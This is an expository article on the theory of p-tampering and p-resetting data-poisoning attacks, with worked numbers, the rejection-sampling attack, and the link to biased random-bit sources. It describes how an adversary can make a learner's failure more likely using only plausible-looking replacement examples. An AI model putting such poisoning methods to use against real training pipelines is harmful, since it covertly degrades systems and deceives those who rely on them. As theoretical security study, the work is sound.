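# p-tampering attacks: biasing a learner by altering a random fraction of its training examples

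## What is a p-tampering attack on a learner?

A p-tampering attack corrupts a machine-learning system's training data. An adversary gains control of each training example with a fixed probability p, independently of the others, and may replace the examples she controls. Each replacement must be an example that the true source of the data could have produced, so she cannot use wrong labels if the source never produces them.

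p-tampering attacks are a type of poisoning attack, in which an adversary alters, adds or removes training data so that the trained system fails. Earlier work on poisoning mostly targeted particular learners. p-tampering interests theorists because it is general. Even under the strict rule about replacements, an adversary can make a failure more likely in any learner for which that failure depends on which training examples happen to be drawn.

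### Learners, examples and errors

A training example is a pair (x, y). The instance x might be the text of an email, and the label y might be "junk" or "wanted". A probability distribution D over such pairs represents the true source of the data. A learner is an algorithm that takes n examples drawn independently from D and outputs a hypothesis h, a rule that assigns a label to every instance. A loss function measures how far the label h(x) is from the correct label y. In classification, the loss is usually 0 when the two agree and 1 when they differ. The risk of h is its expected loss on a new example drawn from D. With this 0–1 loss, the risk is the probability that h mislabels the new example.

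A learning problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class has risk zero. The usual standard of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A PAC learner outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random training examples, a hypothesis of risk at most ε. In its original form, the guarantee must hold for every distribution D. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, point out that this requirement is milder than it sounds, because the risk is measured on the same distribution that supplied the training data. Examples too rare to appear in training therefore add little to the risk.

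Even a good learner fails on some unrepresentative training sets, and the δ in this definition bounds the probability of drawing one. An adversary who cannot change the learning algorithm can still try to make such sets more likely.

Suppose that 3 in 100 examples from the source are of a rare, informative kind and the rest are common. The learner receives n = 100 examples and labels a certain test point correctly if at least one of them is rare, and wrongly otherwise. For example, the learner might be a mail filter that wrongly files a message as junk if its training set contained no mail in the same language, which makes up 3 percent of all mail. The average training set contains three rare examples, but the chance that it contains none is 0.97^100, or about one in 21. An attacker wants this bad event to happen. Its probability without an attack is written μ, so here μ ≈ 0.048.

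### From malicious noise to honest-looking tampering

The study of learners under attack goes back to Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), which considered what is now known as malicious noise. In Kearns and Li's full definition, each request for an example has a fixed, independent probability of error. The learner receives an honest draw unless an error occurs, in which case it receives a point about which Kearns and Li make "absolutely no assumptions". An adversary with unlimited computing power may have chosen that point, knowing the rule to be learned, the distribution and the learner's current internal state.

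Kearns and Li also had ordinary sources of error in mind, such as a teacher who is sometimes wrong, a bad transmission line or a hardware fault. They assumed worst-case errors because the PAC model assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, and they thought it odd to demand that much generality while assuming that the errors have some convenient form.

Malicious noise is very strong because it permits false labels. An adversary who controls a tenth of the rare-example learner's training set can fill her ten or so places with wrongly labeled examples of the rare kind, which would outnumber the fewer than three genuine ones. A learner that follows the majority label would then not often get the test point right. The classic proofs that learning fails under malicious noise also use wrong labels, which in the right proportion can make two different target rules look identical to the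 learner.

p-tampering keeps the random, independent control and takes away the false labels, along with any example that could never occur. It also removes a freedom that is easier to overlook. In those classic proofs the distribution is a special one, built to make learning hard, whereas a p-tampering adversary has to work with whatever distribution she finds.

The restricted model came from cryptography. Austrin, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Cryptography with Tamperable Randomness*, imagined a virus that observes a computer's internal state, cannot communicate with the outside world, and can change each random bit with independent probability p as the computer generates it. They proved that such a virus can break encryption schemes and several other basic cryptographic tools. In 2017, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody extended the attack to machine learning by moving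 from single bits to blocks, units of random input that the adversary changes as a whole. They treated a training example as one kind of block. A training set is also random input, and a learner's guarantee depends on its distribution much as the secrecy of an encryption scheme depends on unbiased random bits. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, then found stronger attacks that run in polynomial time, and proved that PAC learning in the realizable case is still essentially possible under p-tampering.

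All of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's p-tampering attacks also work as malicious noise, but an attack that relies on false labels has no counterpart under p-tampering. They note a small difference in what the two adversaries know: Valiant's malicious-noise adversary knows the learner's current state, while theirs knows the examples so far. Either kind of knowledge is enough for their attacks, which only need to continue the learner's computation from its current point.

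### The definition, step by step

Write S = (d₁, …, dₙ) for the honest examples and Ŝ = (d̂₁, …, d̂ₙ) for the sequence that the learner actually receives. The support of D, written Supp(D), is the set of all examples to which D gives a probability above zero. An attack consists of a tampering algorithm, Tam, and Mahloujifar and colleagues define its effect one example at a time, for i from 1 to n:

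1. The source draws dᵢ from D.
2. With probability 1 − p the example stays as it is, so d̂ᵢ = dᵢ.
3. With probability p the adversary takes over. Tam receives the number n, the earlier examples d̂₁, …, d̂ᵢ₋₁ as they now stand, and the current example dᵢ. It outputs some d̂ᵢ in Supp(D).

Tam may be randomized and may draw extra samples from D. The adversary knows the learning algorithm, so she can run it privately to find out what a given replacement would do. The earlier examples in Tam's input may include ones she planted, but the input does not include the originals she overwrote. The known attacks do not need those originals, and the positive results that Mahloujifar and colleagues prove for learners hold even against an adversary who remembers them.

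The order of events limits her more, because she must choose d̂ᵢ before the source draws the next example and so cannot look at the whole training set before picking the most damaging changes. This order comes from the original setting, where a computer generates random bits as it needs them, and it also suits a learner that receives data over time. She also cannot choose which examples she gets to change, since they are selected at random. With n = 100 and p = 0.1, she gets ten on average, but she might get six in one run and fourteen in another. An adversary who can choose which examples to change can be much more dangerous.

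The adversary's best plan against the rare-example learner is to replace a rare example with a common one whenever she controls its place. A given place then holds a rare example only if the source produces one (probability 0.03) and the adversary has no control there (probability 0.9), so the probability of a rare example falls to 0.027. The learner now fails with probability 0.973^100, or about 0.065. The attack has raised the failure rate from one training set in 21 to about one in 15, a relative increase of 36 percent.

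The attacker gets this result with very few changes. She controls an average of ten examples per training set but alters one only when it happens to be rare, so she makes an average of 0.3 alterations. In 74 percent of runs she changes nothing.

This learner is easy to attack because only one kind of example matters, and always in the same way. For an arbitrary learner, the harmful replacement may depend on all the earlier examples, and the attacker needs a general method to find it.

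### Why the altered examples look genuine

Every replacement lies in the support of D, so the honest source could have produced it. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody call such attacks "defensible" because nobody could prove in court that the data did not arise honestly. This holds for the whole training set as well as for each example. In the running example, the worst training set the adversary can produce is one hundred common examples, which the honest source produces 4.8 percent of the time.

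The defence shows that the data were possible, not that they were likely. Mahloujifar and colleagues mention an adversary who keeps repeating the same example, so that the learner has fewer distinct examples than it appears to have. If that example has a probability of one in a million, ten copies among a hundred draws are possible, but nobody would believe they arose by chance. The definition allows even an attack this obvious. The attack on the rare-example learner is much less obvious, since it only lowers the average number of rare examples from 3 to 2.7. No one could detect that change in a single training set, but someone could detect it by comparing thousands of training sets with clean data from the same source.

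The 2017 and 2018 papers differ slightly on which examples the adversary may use. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's formal 2017 definition of a tampered source of training data allows any correctly labelled example, including one that D would never produce. The 2018 definition also requires the example to be in the support of D. The narrower rule better fits the idea of a defensible attack, because an example with probability zero would expose the adversary even if its label were correct.

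Calling this "correct-label" poisoning assumes that the original distribution contains only correct labels, a condition Mahloujifar and colleagues state in a footnote. Suppose instead that human annotators supply the labels and have a 1 percent chance of mislabelling any instance. Then every wrongly labelled pair has a positive probability and belongs to the support. A p-tampering adversary may replace every example she tampers with by a wrongly labelled pair, which makes her almost as free as the adversary in Valiant's model. This cannot happen in the realizable case with 0–1 loss, because a rule with zero risk must agree with every pair in the support, so each instance can have only one label.

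### Does it help to see the example first?

In step 3 the adversary sees dᵢ before she decides what to do with it, but this gives her no advantage here. Consider a blind adversary who controls place i but cannot see dᵢ. She can draw her own sample, d′ᵢ, from D and output whatever an adversary who saw d′ᵢ in step 3 would output. The sample d′ᵢ has the same distribution as dᵢ, and dᵢ is discarded, so given what came before, it has no further influence. The tampered training set therefore has exactly the same distribution in both cases. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody add the condition that if Tam has to run efficiently, the adversary needs an efficient way to sample from D.

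A blind adversary can attack the rare-example learner even more simply, by putting a common example in every place she controls. The failure probability is again 0.973^100. Anyone who kept a copy of the original data could see a difference between the two attacks, because the blind adversary overwrites about ten examples in each training set, while the sighted one overwrites 0.3 on average.

The argument depends on the adversary gaining control of training examples at random, regardless of their content. If she can choose which examples to alter, seeing them first helps her because she can target the ones worth removing.

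### p-resetting

A weaker form of the attack is called p-resetting. The adversary still gains control of each example independently with probability p, but she can then only keep dᵢ or replace it with a single fresh random draw from D, which she must accept whatever it turns out to be.

This fits situations in which someone can restart a random process but cannot dictate its result. Mahloujifar and colleagues trace the idea to work by Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman on extracting random numbers from the Bitcoin blockchain when an adversary holds a share p of the computing power. In machine learning, the adversary could be someone who assembles a training set from a larger pool of genuine examples and occasionally skips one. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate that the pool needs only about (1 + p)·n examples, or 110 in the running example, whereas a general p-tampering adversary looking for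 one particular replacement might have to go through many more.

Resetting is nearly as effective as full tampering against the rare-example learner. The adversary resets each rare example that falls under her control, and the fresh draw is rare again only 3 times in 100. Each training example is then rare with probability 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.02709, so the learner fails with probability 0.97291^100, or about 0.064, compared with 0.065 under full tampering. The gap is small because almost any fresh draw suits the adversary. When harmful examples are scarce, a random draw seldom produces one, so being able to choose the replacement gives her a larger advantage over resetting.

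### One test point, or the whole distribution

The attack described so far is targeted. The adversary knows in advance the test example on which she wants the learner to fail, and Tam receives that example as an extra input that it can read but not change. She may, for example, want the filter to let through one message that she is sending. She measures success by the average error at that example, which is the expected loss there over the random training set and any randomness inside the learner. With 0–1 loss, this is the probability that the learner labels the example wrongly. The ε of PAC learning does not apply, because the test example is no longer drawn at random.

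In a non-targeted attack, the adversary wants a hypothesis that does badly overall, and the bad event is a risk above some threshold ε. For a PAC learner, the probability of that event without an attack is at most δ. In both targeted and non-targeted attacks, the adversary picks a function of the training set that equals 1 when the bad event happens and 0 otherwise, and tries to raise its expected value. But the same training set can give a targeted attacker what she wants without helping a non-targeted one. Suppose that the test point in the running example is of the rare kind, and that the learner always labels the common kind correctly. A training set without rare examples then produces a hypothesis that is wrong on 3 percent of cases, including the test point. If ε is 0.01, both attackers succeed. If ε is 0.05, only the targeted attacker does, because the hypothesis still meets the PAC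 standard.

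## How can control of random examples make a chosen failure more likely?

An adversary attacking an arbitrary learner needs a way to measure how harmful an example is. She first writes her goal as a function f that gives every possible training set S a value between 0 and 1. In a non-targeted attack, f(S) is 1 if the trained hypothesis has risk at least ε, and 0 otherwise. In a targeted attack, f(S) is the expected loss at the test example after training on S. This loss can lie between 0 and 1 if the learner is randomized.

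The average of f over honest training sets is μ, and the adversary wants a higher average over tampered ones. Theorists call a method that raises the average of every such f a biasing attack. It works against every learner whose loss lies between 0 and 1, regardless of the learner's inner workings.

### Following the partial average

When the adversary chooses example i, she doesn't know which examples will follow, so she cannot compute f(S). She can instead use the partial average f̂(d₁, …, dᵢ), or f̂ᵢ for short. This is the expected value of f when the first i examples are fixed, including any she has planted, and the rest come from the source without tampering. The partial average starts at f̂₀ = μ, before any examples arrive, and ends at f̂ₙ = f(S), after the last one.

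For the rare-example learner, f is 1 if all 100 examples are common and 0 otherwise. The partial average starts at 0.048 and grows by a factor of 1/0.97 with each common example, reaching 0.218 after 50 common examples and 0.737 after 90. If a rare example appears, the partial average drops to 0 and stays there.

An honest draw can raise or lower the partial average, but the expected change is zero. At the first place, for instance, a common example (probability 0.97) raises it from 0.0476 to 0.0490 and a rare one (probability 0.03) lowers it to 0, so the expected value is 0.97 × 0.0490, which is again about 0.0476. The adversary has to make the partial average rise in expectation at the places she controls. She can do this wherever the possible examples lead to different values of f̂ᵢ, because some of those values must be above f̂ᵢ₋₁ and she can favour the examples that produce them. If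 every possible example leads to the same value, controlling that place doesn't help her.

An adversary could insert whichever example has the highest partial average. Against the rare-example learner, this is the tailored attack, which always inserts a common example. But when a learner reads images or long texts, there may be so many possible examples that finding the best one could take exponential time. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this search by using an adversary that only draws examples from D and decides whether to keep them.

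### The ideal p-tampering attack

Suppose that the adversary can look up any partial average for free. This assumption makes the attack "ideal"; a real attacker would estimate the averages by completing the training set many times with random draws. When she gains control of place i, she proceeds as follows:

1. She takes the honest example dᵢ as her candidate.
2. She computes f̂ᵢ with the candidate in place i, and rejects the candidate with probability (1 − f̂ᵢ) / (2 − p − (1 − p)·f̂ᵢ₋₁).
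3. If she keeps the candidate, the place is filled. If she rejects it, she draws a new candidate from D and returns to step 2.

The fraction in step 2 is always a valid probability, since its numerator lies between 0 and 1 and its denominator is never below 1. A candidate that makes the failure certain has f̂ᵢ = 1, so she never rejects it. The lower f̂ᵢ is, the more likely she is to reject the candidate. The denominator is the same for all candidates at a given place, so it affects how strict she is overall but not how the candidates rank. Its form also makes the result easy to calculate.

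Every candidate comes from D, so the attack satisfies the rule that examples must come from D's support. The loop could run for a long time, but on average the attacker looks at no more than (2 − p)/(1 − p) candidates for each place she controls, which is about 2.1 when p = 0.1.

Mahloujifar and colleagues state the attack for functions with values between −1 and 1, with rejection probability (1 − f̂ᵢ)/(3 − p − (1 − p)·f̂ᵢ₋₁). Replacing f with 2f − 1 in this formula gives the version above, and all the formulas in this section are rescaled in the same way.

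### What the attack does to the distribution

We next compare the probability that a particular example d ends up in place i with its honest probability. When d comes up, the adversary rejects it with probability r = (1 − f̂ᵢ)/B, where B = 2 − p − (1 − p)·f̂ᵢ₋₁. The average of f̂ᵢ over honest draws is f̂ᵢ₋₁, so she rejects a random candidate with probability c = (1 − f̂ᵢ₋₁)/B.

At a place she controls, d can win in the first round, or in the second after one rejection, and so on. The chance of this is the honest probability of d multiplied by

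(1 − r)(1 + c + c² + …) = (1 − r)/(1 − c).

Putting in the values of r and c cancels B and leaves

(1 − r)/(1 − c) = [(1 − p)(1 − f̂ᵢ₋₁) + f̂ᵢ] / (1 − p + p·f̂ᵢ₋₁).

She controls the place only with probability p. With probability 1 − p the honest example stays, which corresponds to a factor of 1. The weighted average of the two cases is

(1 − p) + p·(1 − r)/(1 − c) = (1 − p + p·f̂ᵢ) / (1 − p + p·f̂ᵢ₋₁).

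This is the factor by which the attack changes the probability of d at place i, given the examples before it.

To get the factor for a whole training set, multiply the factors for its n places. The numerator at each place is the denominator at the next, so almost everything cancels. With three examples, the product is

(1 − p + p·f̂₁)/(1 − p + p·f̂₀) × (1 − p + p·f̂₂)/(1 − p + p·f̂₁) × (1 − p + p·f̂₃)/(1 − p + p·f̂₂),

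and only the first denominator and the last numerator survive. Since f̂₀ = μ and f̂ₙ = f(S), the attack multiplies the probability of each training set S by

(1 − p + p·f(S)) / (1 − p + p·μ).

The new average of f follows in one line. Weighting f(S) by this factor and averaging over honest training sets gives [(1 − p)·μ + p·E(f²)] / (1 − p + p·μ). The variance, Var(f), is E(f²) − μ², so the new average equals

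μ + p·Var(f) / (1 − p + p·μ).

The ideal attack achieves exactly this gain. An attacker who estimates the partial averages can get as close to it as she likes, but getting closer takes more running time.

The variance appears because it measures how much f depends on which training examples happen to be drawn. If f has the same value on every training set, its variance is zero and no change to the data can move its average.

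For a yes-or-no failure, Var(f) is μ(1 − μ) and the new probability simplifies to μ/(1 − p + p·μ). The attack therefore multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure) by exactly 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.1, the odds rise by 11 percent, regardless of the learner or the number of examples it receives.

The ideal attack produces the same distribution as an adversary who tampers with no individual example but inspects each finished training set. If the set is harmless, she discards it with probability p and draws a new one, to which the same rule applies. Harmless sets then lose a share p of their weight relative to harmful ones, just as in the formula. The ideal attack achieves this one example at a time, without seeing the finished set. The gain is modest because controlling about ten examples in a hundred helps the attacker no more than a one-in-ten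 chance to reject each harmless set.

Under this formula, tampering makes any training set at most 1/(1 − p) times as likely as it would be under honest sampling, and at least 1 − p times as likely. With p = 0.1, these limits are about 1.11 and 0.9, so a single training set gives almost no evidence of whether tampering occurred.

### The general attack on the rare-example learner

With μ = 0.0476 and p = 0.1, the ideal attack raises the failure probability to 0.0476/0.9048, or about 0.0526. About one training set in 19 then produces the failure, instead of one in 21. The tailored attack raises the probability to 0.065.

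The general attack does worse because it barely lowers the chance of a rare example early on. The table shows the chance that the next training example is rare when none has been so far. Without tampering, this chance is 0.0300 throughout, and the tailored attack keeps it at 0.0270.

| Place | Partial average before the draw | Chance of a rare example under the ideal attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.0298 |
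| 51 | 0.218 | 0.0293 |
| 91 | 0.737 | 0.0277 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.0271 |

At the first place, the adversary rejects a common candidate with probability 0.51 and a rare one with probability 0.54. These probabilities are close because a rare example there would lower the partial average by only 0.048, since the learner will probably see a rare example later anyway. At the last place, a rare example would prevent a failure that is otherwise certain, so she rejects a rare candidate with probability 0.97 and keeps every common one.

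This restraint needlessly weakens the attack here, because the adversary loses nothing by removing a rare example early. The tailored attack does so at every opportunity. Over 100 places, its small advantages make the all-common training set 1.36 times as likely as before, whereas the general attack can never exceed a factor of 1.11. For a different attack, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018) later proved in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* that an attacker can raise the probability of a yes-or-no event to at least μ^(1−p). That is 0.0645 here, much closer to the tailored attack's result.

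### The same attack with a single redraw

A p-resetting adversary gets only one fresh draw, so her ideal attack has no loop. When she controls place i, she rejects the honest example with probability

(1 − f̂ᵢ) / (1 + p·f̂ᵢ₋₁)

and, if she rejects it, puts one new draw from D in its place.

Let r again be the probability that she rejects a particular example d, and c the probability that she rejects a random one, which is now (1 − f̂ᵢ₋₁)/(1 + p·f̂ᵢ₋₁). At a place she controls, d can be the original and survive, or it can arrive as the replacement for something else. Together these give a factor of 1 − r + c. Including the places she does not control, the overall factor is

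1 + p·(c − r) = 1 + p·(f̂ᵢ − f̂ᵢ₋₁)/(1 + p·f̂ᵢ₋₁) = (1 + p·f̂ᵢ)/(1 + p·f̂ᵢ₋₁).

The product telescopes as before. The attack multiplies the probability of each training set by (1 + p·f(S))/(1 + p·μ), and the average of f rises by

p·Var(f) / (1 + p·μ).

For a yes-or-no failure, resetting multiplies the odds by 1 + p, compared with 1/(1 − p) for full tampering. The two factors are almost equal when p is small. For example, the rare-example learner fails with probability 0.0521 under resetting and 0.0526 under full tampering. The gap widens as p increases, because 1 + p never exceeds 2 while 1/(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

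If a proportion η of the source's labels are wrong, a p-resetting adversary can raise that proportion to at most (1 + p)·η, as Mahloujifar and colleagues point out in a shorter version of their paper. With 1 percent of labels wrong and p = 0.1, she can reach 1.1 percent, compared with nearly 11 percent under full tampering.

Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman had earlier shown that the same kind of adversary could raise an event's probability from one half by p/12 when each block is uniformly random. The formula above gives an increase of p/(4 + 2p), which is between two and three times as large, and it holds for blocks with any distribution.

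The fast attack that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody published in 2017 also only resets, and it uses no partial averages. The adversary takes a candidate for place i, completes the training set with random draws and evaluates f on the result. She keeps the candidate with probability equal to that value and otherwise replaces it with one new draw. Averaged over the random completions, she rejects a candidate with probability 1 − f̂ᵢ, and the factor at each place is 1 + p·(f̂ᵢ − f̂ᵢ₋₁).

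The older attack pushes slightly harder at every step than the 2018 version, which divides the same push by 1 + p·f̂ᵢ₋₁. But the older attack's factors do not cancel when multiplied. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody needed a long and difficult argument to bound their product, and could prove a gain of p/(3 + 5p) times the variance. At p = 0.1 that is 0.029 times the variance, while the 2018 resetting attack guarantees at least 0.091 times. Yet on the rare-example learner, the older attack would raise the failure probability to 0.0523, slightly above the 2018 attack's 0.0521. Most of the apparent improvement in this case comes from being able to calculate the newer attack's result.

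For full tampering, the advance was in running time. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already written down the final distribution derived above and proved that some tampering algorithm produces it, but their proof did not give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every f with values between 0 and 1. The rejection rule runs in polynomial time for all such f when the attacker uses estimates of the partial averages instead of exact values.

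### Raising the error on one test example

Putting the expected loss at a chosen test example in place of f gives the result for targeted attacks. For any learner, any distribution D and any loss between 0 and 1, a p-tampering adversary can raise the average error at that example from μ to

μ + p·Var(f)/(1 − p + p·μ),

less an error term that she can make as small as she likes. A p-resetting adversary can do the same with 1 + p·μ in the denominator. She can run either attack in polynomial time if she can sample from D efficiently and compute f efficiently.

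The size of the increase depends on the variance of f. If a deterministic learner mislabels the test example after half of all possible training sets, the variance is 0.25, and an attack with p = 0.1 raises the error from 0.5 to 0.526. A learner that ignores its data and labels the example by tossing a coin also has an average error of 0.5, but f equals 0.5 on every training set, so the variance is zero and the adversary cannot raise the error. A learner that uses both data and chance might have an error probability of 0.4 after half of the training sets and 0.6 after the rest. The variance is then 0.01, and the attack adds only about 0.001 to the error.

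Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that the variance can be negligible even when the average error is substantial, but say this cannot happen in natural cases, such as when the classifier is deterministic. That example covers many classical methods, but it does not obviously cover a neural network that starts from random weights and reads its data in random order, because some of the network's errors may depend more on those random choices than on the data. If so, f takes intermediate values and its variance shrinks.

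The stronger bound can still apply to such a learner if the adversary has more than just control over training examples. In the multi-party paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest treating the learner's random choices as further blocks in the sequence that the adversary tampers with. Alternatively, the adversary may know those choices, which is plausible if they come from a public source of random numbers. The learner is then deterministic from her point of view.

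### Raising the failure probability of a PAC learner

Suppose that a deterministic learner outputs a hypothesis of risk at least ε with probability δ. This is a yes-or-no event, so the ideal attack raises its probability from δ to

δ + p·(δ − δ²)/(1 − p + p·δ) = δ/(1 − p + p·δ),

and resetting raises it to (1 + p)·δ/(1 + p·δ). A learner that fails 5 percent of the time fails 5.52 percent of the time under tampering with p = 0.1, and 5.47 percent under resetting.

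The polynomial-time version of the result guarantees this probability for hypotheses with a risk of at least 0.99·ε, rather than the ideal version's ε. The attacker cannot compute the risk of a hypothesis exactly, because that would mean averaging over the whole of D, so she tests the hypothesis on a large sample and counts it as bad if its error on the sample is at least 0.995·ε. With a big enough sample, her estimate is within 0.005·ε of the true risk except with tiny probability. When the estimate is that close, she counts every hypothesis with a risk of ε or more as bad, and none with a risk below 0.99·ε.

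Her substitute event includes the original one, so it starts with a probability of at least δ. The function δ/(1 − p + p·δ) increases with δ, so a higher start can only lead to a higher finish, and the bound carries over. The chance of a misleading estimate costs her a further e⁻ⁿ, which is negligible for a hundred examples. (Some lines of the published proof multiply the gain by p twice. This is a slip, and the corollary itself has the right formula.)

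The gap between 0.99·ε and ε makes no difference to the rare-example learner if its risk is either 0 or 0.03 and ε is 0.01. It could matter for a learner whose risk often lands just below ε. Suppose that the risk reaches ε in 5 percent of honest runs and 0.99·ε in 6 percent. The corollary then guarantees the attacker only a 5.52 percent chance of reaching the lower threshold, which is less than the 6 percent she has without tampering. She can avoid this problem by testing on a larger sample to narrow the gap, since the argument doesn't depend on the figure 0.99.

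### Is the error "essentially one" after the attack?

For moderate p, the theorems of Mahloujifar and colleagues do not support their introduction's claim that poisoning attacks, including their own, amplify small and perhaps acceptable error rates until the error probability is "essentially one". The table gives the failure probability after the ideal p-tampering attack for several starting values.

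| Failure probability without attack | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.095 | 0.345 |
| 0.50 | 0.526 | 0.667 | 0.909 |

This attack would need to control more than 99.9 percent of the examples to raise the failure rate from 5 percent to 99 percent. At p = 0.1, it reaches 99 percent only if the learner already fails 98.9 percent of the time.

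The remark does not hold for all learners, even with better attacks. Against the rare-example learner with p = 0.1, no adversary can exceed the 0.065 that the tailored attack achieves, because she cannot remove rare examples that arrive in places she doesn't control.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also go further than the bounds warrant when they conclude that a learner must do "much better" without an attack if it is to resist one. With p = 0.1, a learner needs a failure rate of 4.5 percent on clean data to keep the rate at 5 percent under the ideal attack. The multi-party paper of the same year gives a more accurate summary: an attacker can add a constant amount to the error if the error was at least a constant to begin with. "Constant" means that the amount does not shrink as the training set grows.

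Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) note in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that in some natural settings an adversary can drastically degrade a learner's predictions while altering a share of the data that shrinks towards zero. Such results depend on the setting, whereas the bounds for p-tampering hold for every learner. Mahloujifar and colleagues expect much stronger attacks to be possible against particular learners and problems.

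## Why is tampered data like a weak source of random bits?

Mahloujifar and colleagues built their attacks on research about random numbers that began in the 1980s, before the study of poisoned data. Many programs need fair, independent random bits, but physical devices produce bits that are slightly biased and may depend on one another. Theorists proved that no program can turn the bits from one natural kind of flawed source into perfect ones, and the proof applies to learners with only small changes.

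### Extractors and Santha–Vazirani sources

A deterministic extractor is a fixed function that turns a string of imperfect random bits into a shorter string, perhaps a single bit, that is almost perfectly random. Theorists also call it seedless because it doesn't need a seed, the short string of truly random bits that other extractors take as a second input.

Omer Reingold's *Correlations and Bias in Deterministic Extraction* (2012) describes a deterministic extractor that John von Neumann designed in the early 1950s. It works on independent tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is unknown but fixed. The extractor takes two tosses at a time and outputs 1 for heads then tails, or 0 for tails then heads. If the two tosses agree, it discards them and takes two more. Heads then tails is exactly as likely as tails then heads, so the output is fair however biased the coin is.

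Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani dropped the assumption that the bits are independent. In a Santha–Vazirani source with bias p, each bit equals 1 with a probability between (1 − p)/2 and (1 + p)/2, whatever the earlier bits were. Within that range, the probability can depend on all the earlier bits, and in the worst case an adversary chooses it. With p = 0.1, she can choose any value from 0.45 to 0.55.

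This is enough to defeat von Neumann's method. An adversary who wants the output to be 1 gives the first bit of each pair a 55 percent chance of being 1. If it is 1, she favours 0 for the second bit, because the pair 1, 0 produces a 1. If the first bit is 0, she favours another 0, so that the method discards the pair. The pair 1, 0 now has probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and the pair 0, 1 has probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Almost 60 percent of the pairs that produce an output therefore produce a 1, whereas a single raw bit would be 1 at most 55 percent of the time.

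### Tampering with one bit at a time

When the blocks are fair bits, p-tampering produces a Santha–Vazirani source. With probability 1 − p the adversary has no control and the bit is fair, which contributes (1 − p)/2 to the probability of a 1. With probability p she chooses the bit. If she always picks 0, the probability of a 1 stays at (1 − p)/2, and if she always picks 1, it rises to (1 − p)/2 + p = (1 + p)/2. By picking at random she can reach any probability in between.

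Conversely, a p-tampering adversary can reproduce any Santha–Vazirani source with bias p. If the source makes the next bit 1 with probability q after a particular history, the adversary inserts a 1 with probability (q − (1 − p)/2)/p whenever she has control after that history. This value lies between 0 and 1 exactly when q lies in the permitted range, so the two models describe the same set of distributions if the adversary has unlimited computing power. An adversary with limited computing power may not be able to compute q.

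### The half-space proof

Santha and Vazirani proved that no deterministic extractor can reduce the bias of these sources, even if it reads thousands of bits to produce a single output bit. Reingold, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson later found a much shorter proof, which Reingold presents in *No Deterministic Extraction from Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2012).

Let f be any function of n bits that equals 1 on exactly half of the 2ⁿ possible strings. Fair bits give every string probability 1/2ⁿ. A biased source can instead give probability (1 + p)/2ⁿ to each string with f = 1 and (1 − p)/2ⁿ to each string with f = 0. The probabilities still add up to 1 because the two groups are equally large. With this source, f equals 1 with probability (1 + p)/2, up from 1/2.

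It remains to check that this distribution is a Santha–Vazirani source. Fix the first few bits and look at the ways in which the string can continue. Equally many continuations have a 1 as the next bit as have a 0; call that number N. Let A be the total weight of the continuations with a 1 and B the total weight of those with a 0, counting each string as 1 + p or 1 − p. Both totals lie between (1 − p)·N and (1 + p)·N. The conditional probability that the next bit is 1 is A/(A + B), which is largest when A is as large and B as small as possible:

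(1 + p)·N / [(1 + p)·N + (1 − p)·N] = (1 + p)/2.

Exchanging A and B gives the minimum, (1 − p)/2. Every bit therefore stays within the permitted range.

If f isn't balanced, it takes one of its two values on at least half of the strings. If exactly half of all the strings are chosen from among these and given the heavier weight, f takes that value with probability at least (1 + p)/2. The name "half-space" refers to the half of all strings that gets the extra weight. The proof also rules out extractors that rely on a stricter promise about the source, because each bit's probability stays in range even when all the other bits, including the later ones, are fixed.

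For example, let f be the majority of three bits and let p = 0.1. The four strings with at least two 1s get probability 0.1375 each, and the other four get 0.1125. The first bit is 1 with probability 0.525, so the adversary uses only half of her permitted influence on it. If the first two bits differ, the third decides the majority, so she makes it 1 with probability 0.55. If the first two agree, the third cannot affect the majority, so she leaves it fair.

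A simpler adversary who made every bit 1 with probability 0.55 would do better here, getting a majority of 1s with probability 0.575. But the half-space source guarantees a probability of 0.55 for every balanced function, and for some functions nothing higher is possible. One example is parity, which equals 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s. However long the string is, the last bit decides the result, and the adversary can give that bit at most a 55 percent chance of taking the value she wants.

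### From an extractor's output to a learner's error

The half-space proof doesn't use the internal structure of f, so f can also be the function that equals 1 on the training sets that make a learner fail.

The variance of a good learner's failure, however, can be near zero, which leaves an attacker little to gain. The designer of an extractor can't reduce variance this way. An extractor must output 0 and 1 about equally often, so the variance of its output is always close to 1/4, the largest possible value.

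An attacker can make an extractor useless by biasing its output in either direction, but an attacker who wants a learner to fail must raise the probability of failure. She can do this by giving the heavier weight to the inputs on which the learner fails, however few there are. The check on A and B works as before, and after the weights are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, the odds of failure have grown by a factor of (1 + p)/(1 − p).

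The proof only defines a distribution. To sample from it one bit at a time, an attacker would have to know A and B at every step, and these are sums over exponentially many strings. The later attacks on learners run in polynomial time because they estimate such sums from random completions.

### From bits to blocks

Suppose a block has the honest distribution D, and the adversary draws it from a distribution Z of her choice when she controls it. The tampered block then has the distribution (1 − p)·D + p·Z, so every value keeps at least 1 − p times its honest probability. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody show that this is the only restriction. To reach any target distribution that meets it, the adversary can compute Z by subtracting (1 − p)·D(a) from the target probability of each value a and dividing by p. The results are never negative and add up to 1, so Z is a valid distribution.

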